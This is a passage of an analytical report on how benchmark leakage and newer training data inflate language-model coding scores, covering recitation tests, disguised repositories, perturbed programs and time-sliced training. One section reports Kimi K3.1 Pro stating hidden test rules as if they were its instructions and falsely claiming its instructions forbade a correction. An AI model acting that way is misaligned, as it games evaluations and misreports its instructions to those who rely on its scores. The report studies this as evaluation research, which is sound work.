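Qin and colleagues calculate an "Anti-Hack" score by marking every leaked problem wrong but keeping it in the total. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's score falls from 85.17 to 68.55, which moves it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's falls only from 77.95 to 76.48. On HumanEval alone, ERNIE's score drops from 100 to 3.66.

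Nobody should conclude that ERNIE could solve only 3.66 percent of HumanEval without leaked answers. If *A* is the Anti-Hack score, *L* the share of problems that leaked and *q* the share of those that the model could have solved unaided, its score without the leak would be

$$S_{\text{clean}} = A + Lq$$

The Anti-Hack score assumes that *q* is zero. HumanEval's problems are short and easy for a current model, so 80 percent might be more realistic. ERNIE would then score about 81, and the leak would have added 19 points instead of 96.

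The published figures also make it possible to work out how well the models did on the problems they didn't recite.

| Model and benchmark | Recited | Score on recited problems | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, HumanEval | 96.3% | 100% | 100% (six problems) |
| ERNIE, OpenBookQA (science questions) | 85.4% | 98.8% | 97.3% |
| ERNIE, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
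| MiMo, HumanEval | 73.8% | 98.9% | 98.3% |

The two groups differ by at most 6 points. Leakage may have added very little to these scores, or the models may have memorized the remaining problems too without reciting them. The second explanation seems likely for ERNIE, given how much it did recite. These figures can't establish which explanation is right, but they show how far an Anti-Hack score can be from a fair estimate.

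Sometimes the correction is too small. Under the same rule, ERNIE reproduced only 6.1 percent of the stricter HumanEval+, presumably because many of the reference programs in HumanEval+ differ from those in HumanEval. Marking those problems wrong lowers ERNIE's score by at most 6.1 points, even though the model has memorized nearly all of the original benchmark.

### Rules that Kimi K3.1 Pro wasn't told

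Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have learned grading rules as well as answers. Qin and colleagues describe a report by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In the report, 23.3 percent of the model's attempts included rules that exist only in the hidden tests, stated as if they were part of its instructions. None of the attempts by its predecessor, Kimi K3, did. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict such a rule, K3.1 Pro still applied the rule.

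Qin and colleagues repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, using an automatic judge to spot the hidden rules. Kimi K3.1 Pro stated at least one hidden rule while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 task for Kimi K3. When the researchers wrote the start of each model's reasoning and had it list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for Kimi K3.

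In one task, the model had to harmonize a tune in the style of Bach. The task doesn't limit how high or low each voice may sing, but the model listed all four ranges that the tests check. Music textbooks also give ranges for these voices, so this example may partly reflect general knowledge. A second example, from a laboratory calculation, is harder to explain that way. Kimi K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction and had a physical reason to make it, but decided against it on the false grounds that its instructions forbade it. The hidden test accepts the resulting answer.

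According to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, the model is a post-trained version of Kimi K3. In post-training, a developer trains an existing model further, often on automatically graded practice tasks. The extra knowledge of hidden rules therefore probably came from post-training and not from a newer web crawl. A model's exposure to a benchmark can rise sharply between versions even if it learns nothing about newer libraries.

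### The same repository under other names

Rewriting a task gives a more direct estimate of what familiarity is worth. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, built a program called SchrodingerRepo that disguises the projects in SWE-bench Verified without changing what the code does. It makes four kinds of change:

1. It rewords the issue and leaves out details that don't matter.
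2. It renames the project's own files, classes and functions. Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`, and every other name containing `Query` would then get `Ledger` too.
3. It changes the order of functions and classes within a file.
4. It rewrites the code near the fault in a different style but with the same behaviour.

The agent sees and types only the new names, and a program translates its commands back to the original names before they run on the real project. The researchers ran the project's tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that everything that had worked still did and that the fault was still there. They made three disguised versions of each task and averaged the results.

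| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

Gemini's figures aren't comparable with the other models' because Gemini was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

Renaming lowered scores the most. On its own, it reduced the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while reordering and rewriting each reduced them by 0.8 to 3.4. Rewording the issue made no difference to either GPT model and lowered DeepSeek's score by 2.0 points. With all four changes, agents also took many more actions, and more than 80 percent of the extra actions went into finding their way around the project. On one Django task, an agent took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

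Names also help people who have never seen a project before. A reader can guess from the name `QuerySet` that the code involves databases, but `LedgerSuite` may mislead them. If disguised code is harder to understand, scores would fall even for a model with no memory of Django.

To check whether the disguise itself made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to 110 tasks from SWE-rebench's March 2026 set, which are newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27 percent of them both with and without the disguise. Since scores fell on familiar tasks but not on these new ones, there is good reason to think the fall came from lost familiarity rather than extra difficulty.

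The control experiment was small, however, and covered only one model. The score of 17.27 percent means the model solved 19 tasks. If disguising the tasks had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved 14 or 15. If the two versions gave different results on a tenth of the tasks, the standard error would be about three tasks, so a loss of four or five could easily have gone undetected.

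The amount of work the model had to do is stronger evidence. Disguising names increased the number of actions GPT-5.4-mini took by 76 percent on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8 percent on the new tasks. It increased the amount of text the model had to read by 255 percent and 22 percent, respectively. Disguised names evidently caused much more trouble in projects the model already knew. Among the new tasks, the increase was also larger in old and widely used projects, which suggests that agents benefit from knowing a project in general, not just from having seen a particular fix.

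SchrodingerRepo doesn't rename outside libraries. In a task to repair scikit-learn, scikit-learn's own functions get new names, but NumPy's keep their usual ones. This isolates the effect of familiarity with the repository under repair. It doesn't isolate contamination, because someone who had only read Django's manual would also know what a `QuerySet` is and would lose that advantage once it was renamed.

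When comparing models, the gaps between their scores matter more than how far each model's score fell. DeepSeek V4 Flash led GPT-5.1 by 28.2 points on the original tasks and by 30.6 on the disguised ones, so familiarity with these repositories doesn't seem to explain its lead. GPT-5.4-mini went from 2.2 points ahead of GPT-5.1 to 0.6 behind, although differences this small could be due to chance.

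### Familiar tasks with new requirements

Unlike SchrodingerRepo, which keeps the right answer the same, MaxxBench, a benchmark by Gavin Lo and Justin Lo, changes it. They took 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, altered the requirements or the starting code, for instance by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the tests to match. Qin and colleagues ran two models on the original and altered tasks.

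| Tasks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original (DeepSWE) | 83.8% | 75.8% |
| Altered (MaxxBench) | 68.0% | 62.5% |
| Fall in points | 15.8 | 13.3 |

Qin and colleagues suggest that models may have become too closely fitted to the original tasks. They distinguish this from leakage, since a developer can train a model on many similar problems without using the test itself. Ordinary leakage is less likely for DeepSWE because, according to Epoch AI, its creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects involved. A model therefore can't have picked up the answers from those projects' code.

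The changed tasks may also be harder. An extra requirement gives a model one more thing to get wrong, and altered starting code may need a longer solution. Chen and colleagues used new tasks as a control, but Qin and colleagues report no equivalent. Testing a model released before DeepSWE would help, because if its score also fell by 13 points, familiarity couldn't be the reason.

Testers could also run the failed solutions through the original tests. A solution that writes `Report.txt` when the task now asks for `report.txt` would pass them, which would suggest that the model had followed the version it knew. If most of the failed solutions also failed the original tests, greater difficulty would be the better explanation. Without such checks, the 13.3 and 15.8 points are upper limits on the effect of familiarity for these two models, and the real effect may be well below them. Kimi K3.1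 Pro also keeps 5.5 points of its 8.0-point lead.

### Programs with one small change

Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, designed an experiment that does identify answers to the old version. They gave a model a short program and an input and asked what the program would return. Then they changed one symbol or keyword so that the result was different. A simple case would be a function that counts the numbers above a limit:

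```python
def count_above(nums, limit):
    return sum(1 for n in nums if n > limit)    # original
    # changed version:            n >= limit

count_above([1, 3, 3, 5], 3)    # original: 1, changed: 3
```

A model that answers 1 for the changed program has given the original program's answer. Yang and colleagues call this reversion. They measured it on 112 common list operations, such as sorting and searching, which any model must have seen many times.

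| Model | Correct on originals | Correct on changed versions | Reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B (November 2023) | 91.7% | 37.3% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 100% | 80.1% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 100% | 98.2% | 0.6% |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 100% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B (March 2025) | 100% | 95.7% | 3.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder gave the old answer more often than the right one, apparently because it recognized the function and stopped following the code. The three newest models, which reason at length before they answer, rarely gave the old answer.

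As a control, the researchers also generated 100 random list-processing programs that no model was likely to have seen, and changed them in the same way. DeepSeek-Coder 33B got 45.8 percent of the originals and 45.5 percent of the changed versions right, so the changes themselves didn't make the programs harder. o3-mini scored above 98 percent on both versions.

GPT-4o and o3-mini have the same published training cutoff, October 2023, but GPT-4o scored 80.1 percent on the changed programs and o3-mini scored 99.9 percent. This is strong evidence that problem solving can improve without newer training data about libraries. But the programs are short and use no libraries, and predicting what one returns is far easier than fixing a bug in Django. A model could reason perfectly about these programs and still depend on memory for an underspecified SWE-bench task.

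Changes that preserve a program's behaviour can also make a model's answers less accurate. In an example from *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (Guan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini correctly predicted that a function would return a list, but predicted a single number after the researchers renamed the variable `lists` to `var1`. Across ten models of that generation, such rewriting lowered scores by up to 40 percent. Some of the drop may come from models no longer recognising code they had memorised, but the name `lists` is also a useful hint about what the variable contains.

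Guan and colleagues then deliberately trained a model on the original benchmark, which affected its results on the rewritten programs only moderately. Rewriting reduces the advantage of having seen a task but doesn't remove it, so a model's score on rewritten tasks may still be somewhat too high.

### Leaked tasks and newer libraries

The evidence for contamination is much stronger than the evidence for a large effect of library coverage, and proof of one is not proof of the other. ERNIE's recitation of HumanEval doesn't show whether it knows the latest version of PyTorch. Similarly, a model that has memorized SWE-bench's old fixes may still write the outdated `np.trapz` for NumPy 2.4.

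The two kinds of exposure can also grow at different times. Coverage of a new library version requires text written after that version appeared, but a developer can add leaked tasks at any point, including in post-training, as probably happened between Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If scores rose because of leaked tasks, that is a reason to distrust the scores, but not a reason to expect the gains to stop if libraries stopped changing.

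SchrodingerRepo comes closest to connecting memorisation with library knowledge, because knowing Django as a user and remembering its past fixes both help an agent navigate the code. But it measures familiarity with old versions of these projects. To test newer library knowledge in the same way, researchers would have to rename the functions that the code imports from external libraries such as NumPy, and compare tasks that use recent functions with tasks that use old ones.

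Contamination can hide the effect of coverage. If a task needs a function that a library added in 2025, two models that have memorized the published solution will both pass, even if only one of them could use the function in a new program. Better library knowledge may therefore not raise a model's score on a leaked benchmark, even though it helps the model's users.

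## How to divide a gain between newer knowledge and better problem solving

A tester who runs an old and a new model on the same tasks, both closed-book and open-book, can put rough numbers on the two causes. If *C* is a closed-book score and *O* an open-book score,

$$C_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{old}} = \left(O_{\text{new}}-O_{\text{old}}\right) + \left[\left(O_{\text{old}}-C_{\text{old}}\right)-\left(O_{\text{new}}-C_{\text{new}}\right)\right]$$

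The left side is the closed-book gain, the figure people usually quote. The first term on the right is the open-book gain, the new model's lead when both models have the documentation. The second term is how much less the new model gains from the documentation than the old model does.

In the earlier 100-task example, the old model solved 50 tasks from memory and the new one 68. Suppose documentation raises these scores to 72 and 80.

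| | Closed-book | Open-book | Benefit from documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 72 | 22 |
| New model | 68 | 80 | 12 |
| Difference | 18 | 8 | −10 |

The new model's lead falls from 18 points to 8 when both models are given the same pages. The remaining 8 points suggest better problem solving. The 10 points that disappear suggest newer knowledge, because the pages give the old model information that the new one already had from training.

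Dividing a gain this way takes more tasks than a simple comparison, because the second term depends on four scores. With a separate set of 100 tasks for each score, the 10-point estimate would have a standard error of about 9 points. With 1,000 tasks for each score, the standard error would be about 3 points. Using the same tasks for all four scores would usually reduce it further.

The Next.js results provide two real cases, though each has only about 21 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored the same with documentation, so the formula attributes all of Opus 4.8's closed-book gain of three tasks to newer knowledge. But their scores with documentation could go no higher, so the test could not show a difference in problem solving. Sonnet 4.6 led Sonnet 4.5 by two tasks closed-book and by three with documentation, so the formula attributes three tasks to problem solving and minus one to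 knowledge.

### Where the division goes wrong

Any four numbers satisfy the equation because the open-book scores cancel, but its two terms don't always measure problem solving and newer knowledge.

Reading a page of documentation teaches a model less than long familiarity with a library does. A model that has learned from thousands of pandas programs also knows which functions people combine and which mistakes they make. If equal familiarity would have raised the old model to 76 instead of 72, its deficit in problem solving would be 4 points, but the formula would give 8. The error can also go the other way, because documentation for the right function reveals which one to use. If that hint helps the old model more than the new one, the formula attributes too much of the gain to knowledge.

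Leaked answers can be counted as either newer knowledge or better problem solving. A new model that has memorised a task's solution passes with or without documentation. The gain on that task counts as newer knowledge if the old model passes when given the right documentation page, and as better problem solving if the old model still fails. Testers can avoid this by using tasks published after both models' training data ended.

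The two causes also interact. Suppose every task needs one recent function and some ordinary code around it. The old model knows the function in 50 percent of tasks and gets the rest of the code right in 60 percent. For the new model, these figures are 80 and 90 percent. If the two abilities are independent, the scores are:

| | Old model's coding (60%) | New model's coding (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's knowledge (50%) | 30 | 45 |
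| New model's knowledge (80%) | 48 | 72 |

The total gain is 42 points, from 30 to 72. Newer knowledge adds 18 points if it comes before better problem solving (30 to 48) and 27 if it comes after (45 to 72). The average is 22.5, but averaging is only a convention. With perfect documentation, the two models would score 60 and 90, so the formula would credit 30 points to problem solving and only 12 to knowledge. When the causes multiply in this way, an open-book test measures problem solving where it has the largest effect, so the formula understates the contribution of newer knowledge.

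The further training in NovelAPIBench is an extreme case, since it raised a small model's score by 11.5 points with documentation but hardly at all without it. The formula would give this model a knowledge term of about minus 10, although the model had only become better at using documentation it still needed.

Liu and colleagues also classified the failures, which helps explain the interaction. Without documentation, the model chose the wrong API in 83.1 percent of tasks. Giving it the API's name cut this to 41.9 percent, but 19.4 percent of tasks then failed because of wrong arguments. Adding the parameters cut the argument failures to 6.6 percent. Each piece of knowledge helped more once the model had avoided the previous type of error.

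### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

A tester who has only closed-book scores can compare the gain on questions about functions that changed with the gain on questions about functions that stayed the same. If newer training data produced the gain, it should be larger for the functions that changed. LibEvoBench's published scores allow this comparison for several generations of models.

| APIs | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | Gain in points | Fall in errors |
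|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 83.8 | 92.0 | 8.2 | 51% |
| Evolving | 71.6 | 86.4 | 14.8 | 52% |

From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, scores rose 6.6 points more on evolving APIs than on stable ones. This difference may not be an effect of newer data, because GPT-5.1 made more errors on evolving APIs and so had more room to improve. Errors roughly halved in both groups, from 16.2 to 8.0 percent on stable APIs and from 28.4 to 13.6 percent on evolving ones. If they had fallen in exactly the same proportion, GPT-5.4 would have scored 86.0 percent on evolving APIs. It scored 86.4 percent, so the higher starting error rate could account for all but 0.4 of the 6.6 points.

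The excess is much larger when models have to name a PyTorch function from its description. There, the stable score rose from 83.6 to 92.4 and the evolving score from 54.8 to 86.1, a difference of 22.5 points between the two gains. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong, are a common way to compare gains that start from different levels:

$$\text{Stable: }\ \ln\frac{92.4}{7.6}-\ln\frac{83.6}{16.4}=2.50-1.63=0.87$$

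$$\text{Evolving: }\ \ln\frac{86.1}{13.9}-\ln\frac{54.8}{45.2}=1.82-0.19=1.63$$

The odds of a right answer rose by a factor of 2.4 on stable APIs and 5.1 on evolving ones. If the odds had also risen by a factor of 2.4 on evolving APIs, GPT-5.4 would have scored 74.3 on them, so its actual score was 11.8 points higher than expected from general improvement. For the overall scores, the same calculation gives nearly equal gains of 0.80 and 0.92.

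However, PyTorch identification is the most favourable of nine such comparisons. The table shows how much more the evolving APIs gained than the stable ones, first in points and then in log-odds.

| Task | PyTorch | NumPy | SciPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| API calling, with a description | +7.8 (+0.32) | −3.2 (−0.29) | +3.9 (+0.07) |
| API identification | +22.5 (+0.76) | +3.1 (−0.09) | +8.6 (+0.29) |
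| Signature recall | +12.2 (+0.07) | +0.6 (−0.12) | +6.0 (−1.20) |

Evolving APIs gained more than stable ones in eight of the nine comparisons when gains are measured in points, but in only five when they are measured in log-odds, and two of those five differences are tiny. The −1.20 for SciPy arises because the score on stable APIs rose from 84.7 to 98.0, and log-odds exaggerate small differences near 100. Log-odds are also only approximate for signature recall, which gives partial credit. No scale is correct for every purpose, but a larger gain for evolving APIs isn't well established if it depends so much on the scale. The evidence for it is strongest in naming PyTorch functions, and PyTorch has the largest share of evolving APIs of the three libraries.

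### Checking other pairs of models

If newer data caused the excess, the excess should appear between models with different training cutoff dates but not between models trained on the same data. The overall LibEvoBench scores provide six pairs of models for checking this.

| Pair | Gain on stable | Gain on evolving | Excess in points | Excess in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.03 |
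| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.4 | +8.2 | +14.8 | +6.6 | +0.13 |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Sonnet 4.6 | +1.5 | +3.9 | +2.4 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash → Gemini 3 Flash | +6.2 | +8.7 | +2.5 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3.5 35B → Qwen3.5 397B | +16.9 | +14.2 | −2.7 | −0.25 |

GPT-5.5's training cutoff is December 2025, four months after GPT-5.4's, and every library version in the test was released before both cutoffs. The extra months could therefore only add more text about versions that GPT-5.4's training data could already have covered. They made no visible difference, perhaps because four months is too short or because GPT-5.4's training data already included enough about those versions.

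The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 is harder to interpret because Cipollone and colleagues don't state a training cutoff for either model, although both cutoffs seem to fall before the newest library versions. The flat scores fit the newer-data explanation if the two cutoffs are close together, but count against it if they are far apart. On PyTorch identification, GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-4.1 on evolving APIs, at 54.8 percent against 60.0. Because these tests measure recall, even a large improvement in problem solving might barely change the scores.

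The Gemini pair is a reason not to credit the excess to later cutoffs. The Pro models of these two generations share a cutoff. If the Flash models do too, Gemini 3 Flash gained 8.7 points on evolving APIs without any later data. On PyTorch identification, its score on stable APIs rose only from 83.0 to 83.4, while its score on evolving APIs rose from 48.2 to 63.7. That is an excess of 0.61 in log-odds, not far below the 0.76 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Google may have collected more code from before the cutoff, or the newer model may have retained more of it.

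The two Qwen models differ mainly in size, and the larger one's advantage is greater on stable APIs than on evolving ones. Size alone therefore probably doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-5.1 more on evolving APIs than on stable ones, unless size has a different effect in OpenAI's models.

This evidence suggests that GPT-5.4 learned more about libraries that change, but it can't show that a later cutoff was the cause. OpenAI may also have changed the model's size, the share of code in its training data, how it filtered that data or how long it trained the model. A causal test has to equalise or control for some of these factors.

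### Giving every model the same preparation

One way to divide a gain is to train all the models on the same task material just before testing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) did this with 56 publicly available models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They were studying "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of what a benchmark tests to choose training material. For example, a developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions because an important benchmark is multiple-choice. This isn't contamination, because the added questions need not include any from the benchmark itself.

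They compared models trained before and after November 2023, with an allowance for how much computation each had used:

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r+\varepsilon$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used in its main training, and *r* is the score from random guessing. *c<sub>e</sub>* is the level of computation at which models start to beat random guessing, *α* is how quickly accuracy then rises, and *ε* is noise. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead in accuracy at equal computation.

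That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The researchers then trained every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and on about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads shrank to about half a point, a difference chance could explain, because the older models improved a great deal while the newer ones improved only a little.

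They also checked whether this method could remove an advantage they had created themselves. They gave some of the older models extra training, which raised scores by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K relative to untouched copies. After all the models received equal training, the difference was 0.6 points on both tests.

The question format explained much of the rest, because the newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, they had no significant lead under the usual scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. When the researchers listed the options as A to D, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. When the researchers removed the lettered options from MMLU, the newer models' lead on it fell to 0.8 points.

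These numbers can't be assumed to hold for coding, because the models had at most 70 billion parameters, all date from 2024 or earlier, and neither benchmark involves software libraries. The causal reading also depends on every model having had so much practice that earlier differences in practice no longer matter.

Equal preparation is meant to reveal a skill the model already has, but it could also teach that skill. After training on 600,000 worked mathematics problems, an older model may be better at mathematics, just as further training in NovelAPIBench corrected some faulty program logic. If a coding gap disappears after equal preparation, the newer model may have had better knowledge, or it may have had better problem-solving skills that the older model could learn with little training. A gap that remains is easier to interpret, because differences in preparation are unlikely to have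 caused it.

For coding, the practice material would have to cover the library versions used in the test but include none of the test's tasks. In the 100-task example, researchers might train both models on the 2025 functions until their scores stopped rising. If the new model still led by 8 points, the result would agree with the open-book test. It would also answer the objection that giving a model a page of documentation doesn't make it as familiar with a library as training does.

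*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) later extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, though not to coding. Its measure of agreement between two benchmarks is Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. With the method, the average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so two benchmarks agreed on about 88 percent of pairs on average instead of 76 percent. Different amounts of preparation had apparently caused much of the earlier disagreement.

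*Leaderboard Incentives* proves that when developers know the rules and compete for rank, current benchmarks create a game with no Nash equilibrium, meaning that some developer can always gain by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning all models equally before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

### What equal preparation would cost

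Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues needed about 10,000 hours on H100 processors to train all 56 models. At a hypothetical rental price of $3 an hour, that would cost about $30,000.

For a frontier model, the extra computation would still be small. Three passes through both sets of practice material come to about 690 million tokens, while Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text data for Claude Opus 5. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so this practice would take less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for one pass through that text. Practice in repairing software would take more computation, because the tasks are longer and the trainer has to run the code. Even a hundred times as many tokens, though, would add less than 1 percent to the computation for that pass.

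Access is the bigger obstacle. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt note that some commercial providers don't make it easy to fine-tune their models, and that many benchmarks no longer come with practice material. OpenAI could run this test on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, but outsiders would need its cooperation.

### Training the same model on text from different years

A cleaner experiment would train otherwise identical models on data with different cutoff dates. Any difference in their scores would then come from the data. Researchers call this time-sliced pretraining, and so far they have mostly used small models and tested how well the models predict text.

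Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year's web pages, with the same amount of training for each. They repeated this with three collections of web text, which together cover 2013 to 2025. Their measure was the excess loss

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

where *L(s,t)* is the prediction error on text from year *t* of a model trained on text from year *s*. Subtracting *L(t,t)* allows for the fact that some years' text is harder to predict.

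The excess loss grew steadily with the number of years between the training text and the test text, and it was larger when the training text was the older of the two. This is direct evidence that the date of the training text matters when everything else stays the same. However, each of these models was trained on only one year's text, whereas a commercial model is trained on old and new text together. We also can't tell from a slightly higher prediction error how many programs would fail.

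In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) came closer to the question about libraries. They trained seven models with 3 billion parameters from scratch, each on all the web text available up to a different cutoff date, from May 2013 to July 2024. Their tests include the official documentation of 16 NumPy releases and 11 PyTorch releases. Besides the cutoff date, the models differ in the amount of training, which grew from 110 billion tokens for the first to 220 billion for the last.

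They also updated a single model month by month, and tried mixing old web pages into the new ones to keep it from forgetting them. The old pages helped the model predict NumPy's documentation but could make it worse at predicting PyTorch's. Recent text therefore seems to matter more for PyTorch, which changes faster. This agrees with the comparison of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, where the excess was clearest on PyTorch and almost absent on NumPy. Again, though, they measured how well the model predicted documentation and did not test whether it could write programs.

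The approach is older than these two studies. *Mind the Gap* (2021) trained 11 models on equal amounts of text from successively earlier periods and tested them all on text from 2018 and 2019. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including one with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English from before 1913. All of these models are small compared with current coding models.

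Keeping later text out of the training data is hard. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) warns that text with the wrong publication date can be included by mistake. The researchers tested their models by asking for the winners of US presidential elections. A model meant to have no training text from after 1999 got 1992 right and the next five elections in the test wrong. But its answer for 2020 included the name "Obama", so its training data may have contained some later text. Coding models could be tested in a similar way, by asking them for functions that a library added after the cutoff.

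*SciTBERT* (2026) builds a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, for every cutoff year, because a list of common word pieces can contain information from later text. In an experiment on library knowledge, this precaution may do more harm than good, because the models would then differ in their tokenizers as well as their training text.

### What a time-sliced test would cost

To divide a coding gain between newer data and better training methods, a developer would need to test four models, one for each combination of old or new data with old or new methods. The scores would fill a table like the one above for knowledge and coding, and would show the two separate effects and their interaction. The developer already has the old model and the new one, but each of the other two would need a complete training run.

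Training frontier models for such a comparison would be very expensive. Li and colleagues' seven models used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, less than an eighth of the text reported for Claude Opus 5 alone, and a frontier model presumably has far more parameters to train on each token. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues considered it infeasible and too expensive to retrain all the public models in their study on the same data, even though those models are much smaller.

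A version that needs less computation could start from one partly trained model. Li and colleagues found that regular updates, with some old data mixed in, came close to matching the series of models trained from scratch on general web text, with 2.6 times less computation. A developer could take a model with data to 2024 and continue training two copies on 500 billion tokens each, one with more text from before 2025 and the other with text up to 2026. Together, the copies would use 1 trillion tokens, a tenth of a 10-trillion-token run. The developer would then need to give both copies the same post-training, with no practice tasks that use the newer functions, and test them on tasks with old functions and tasks with new ones.
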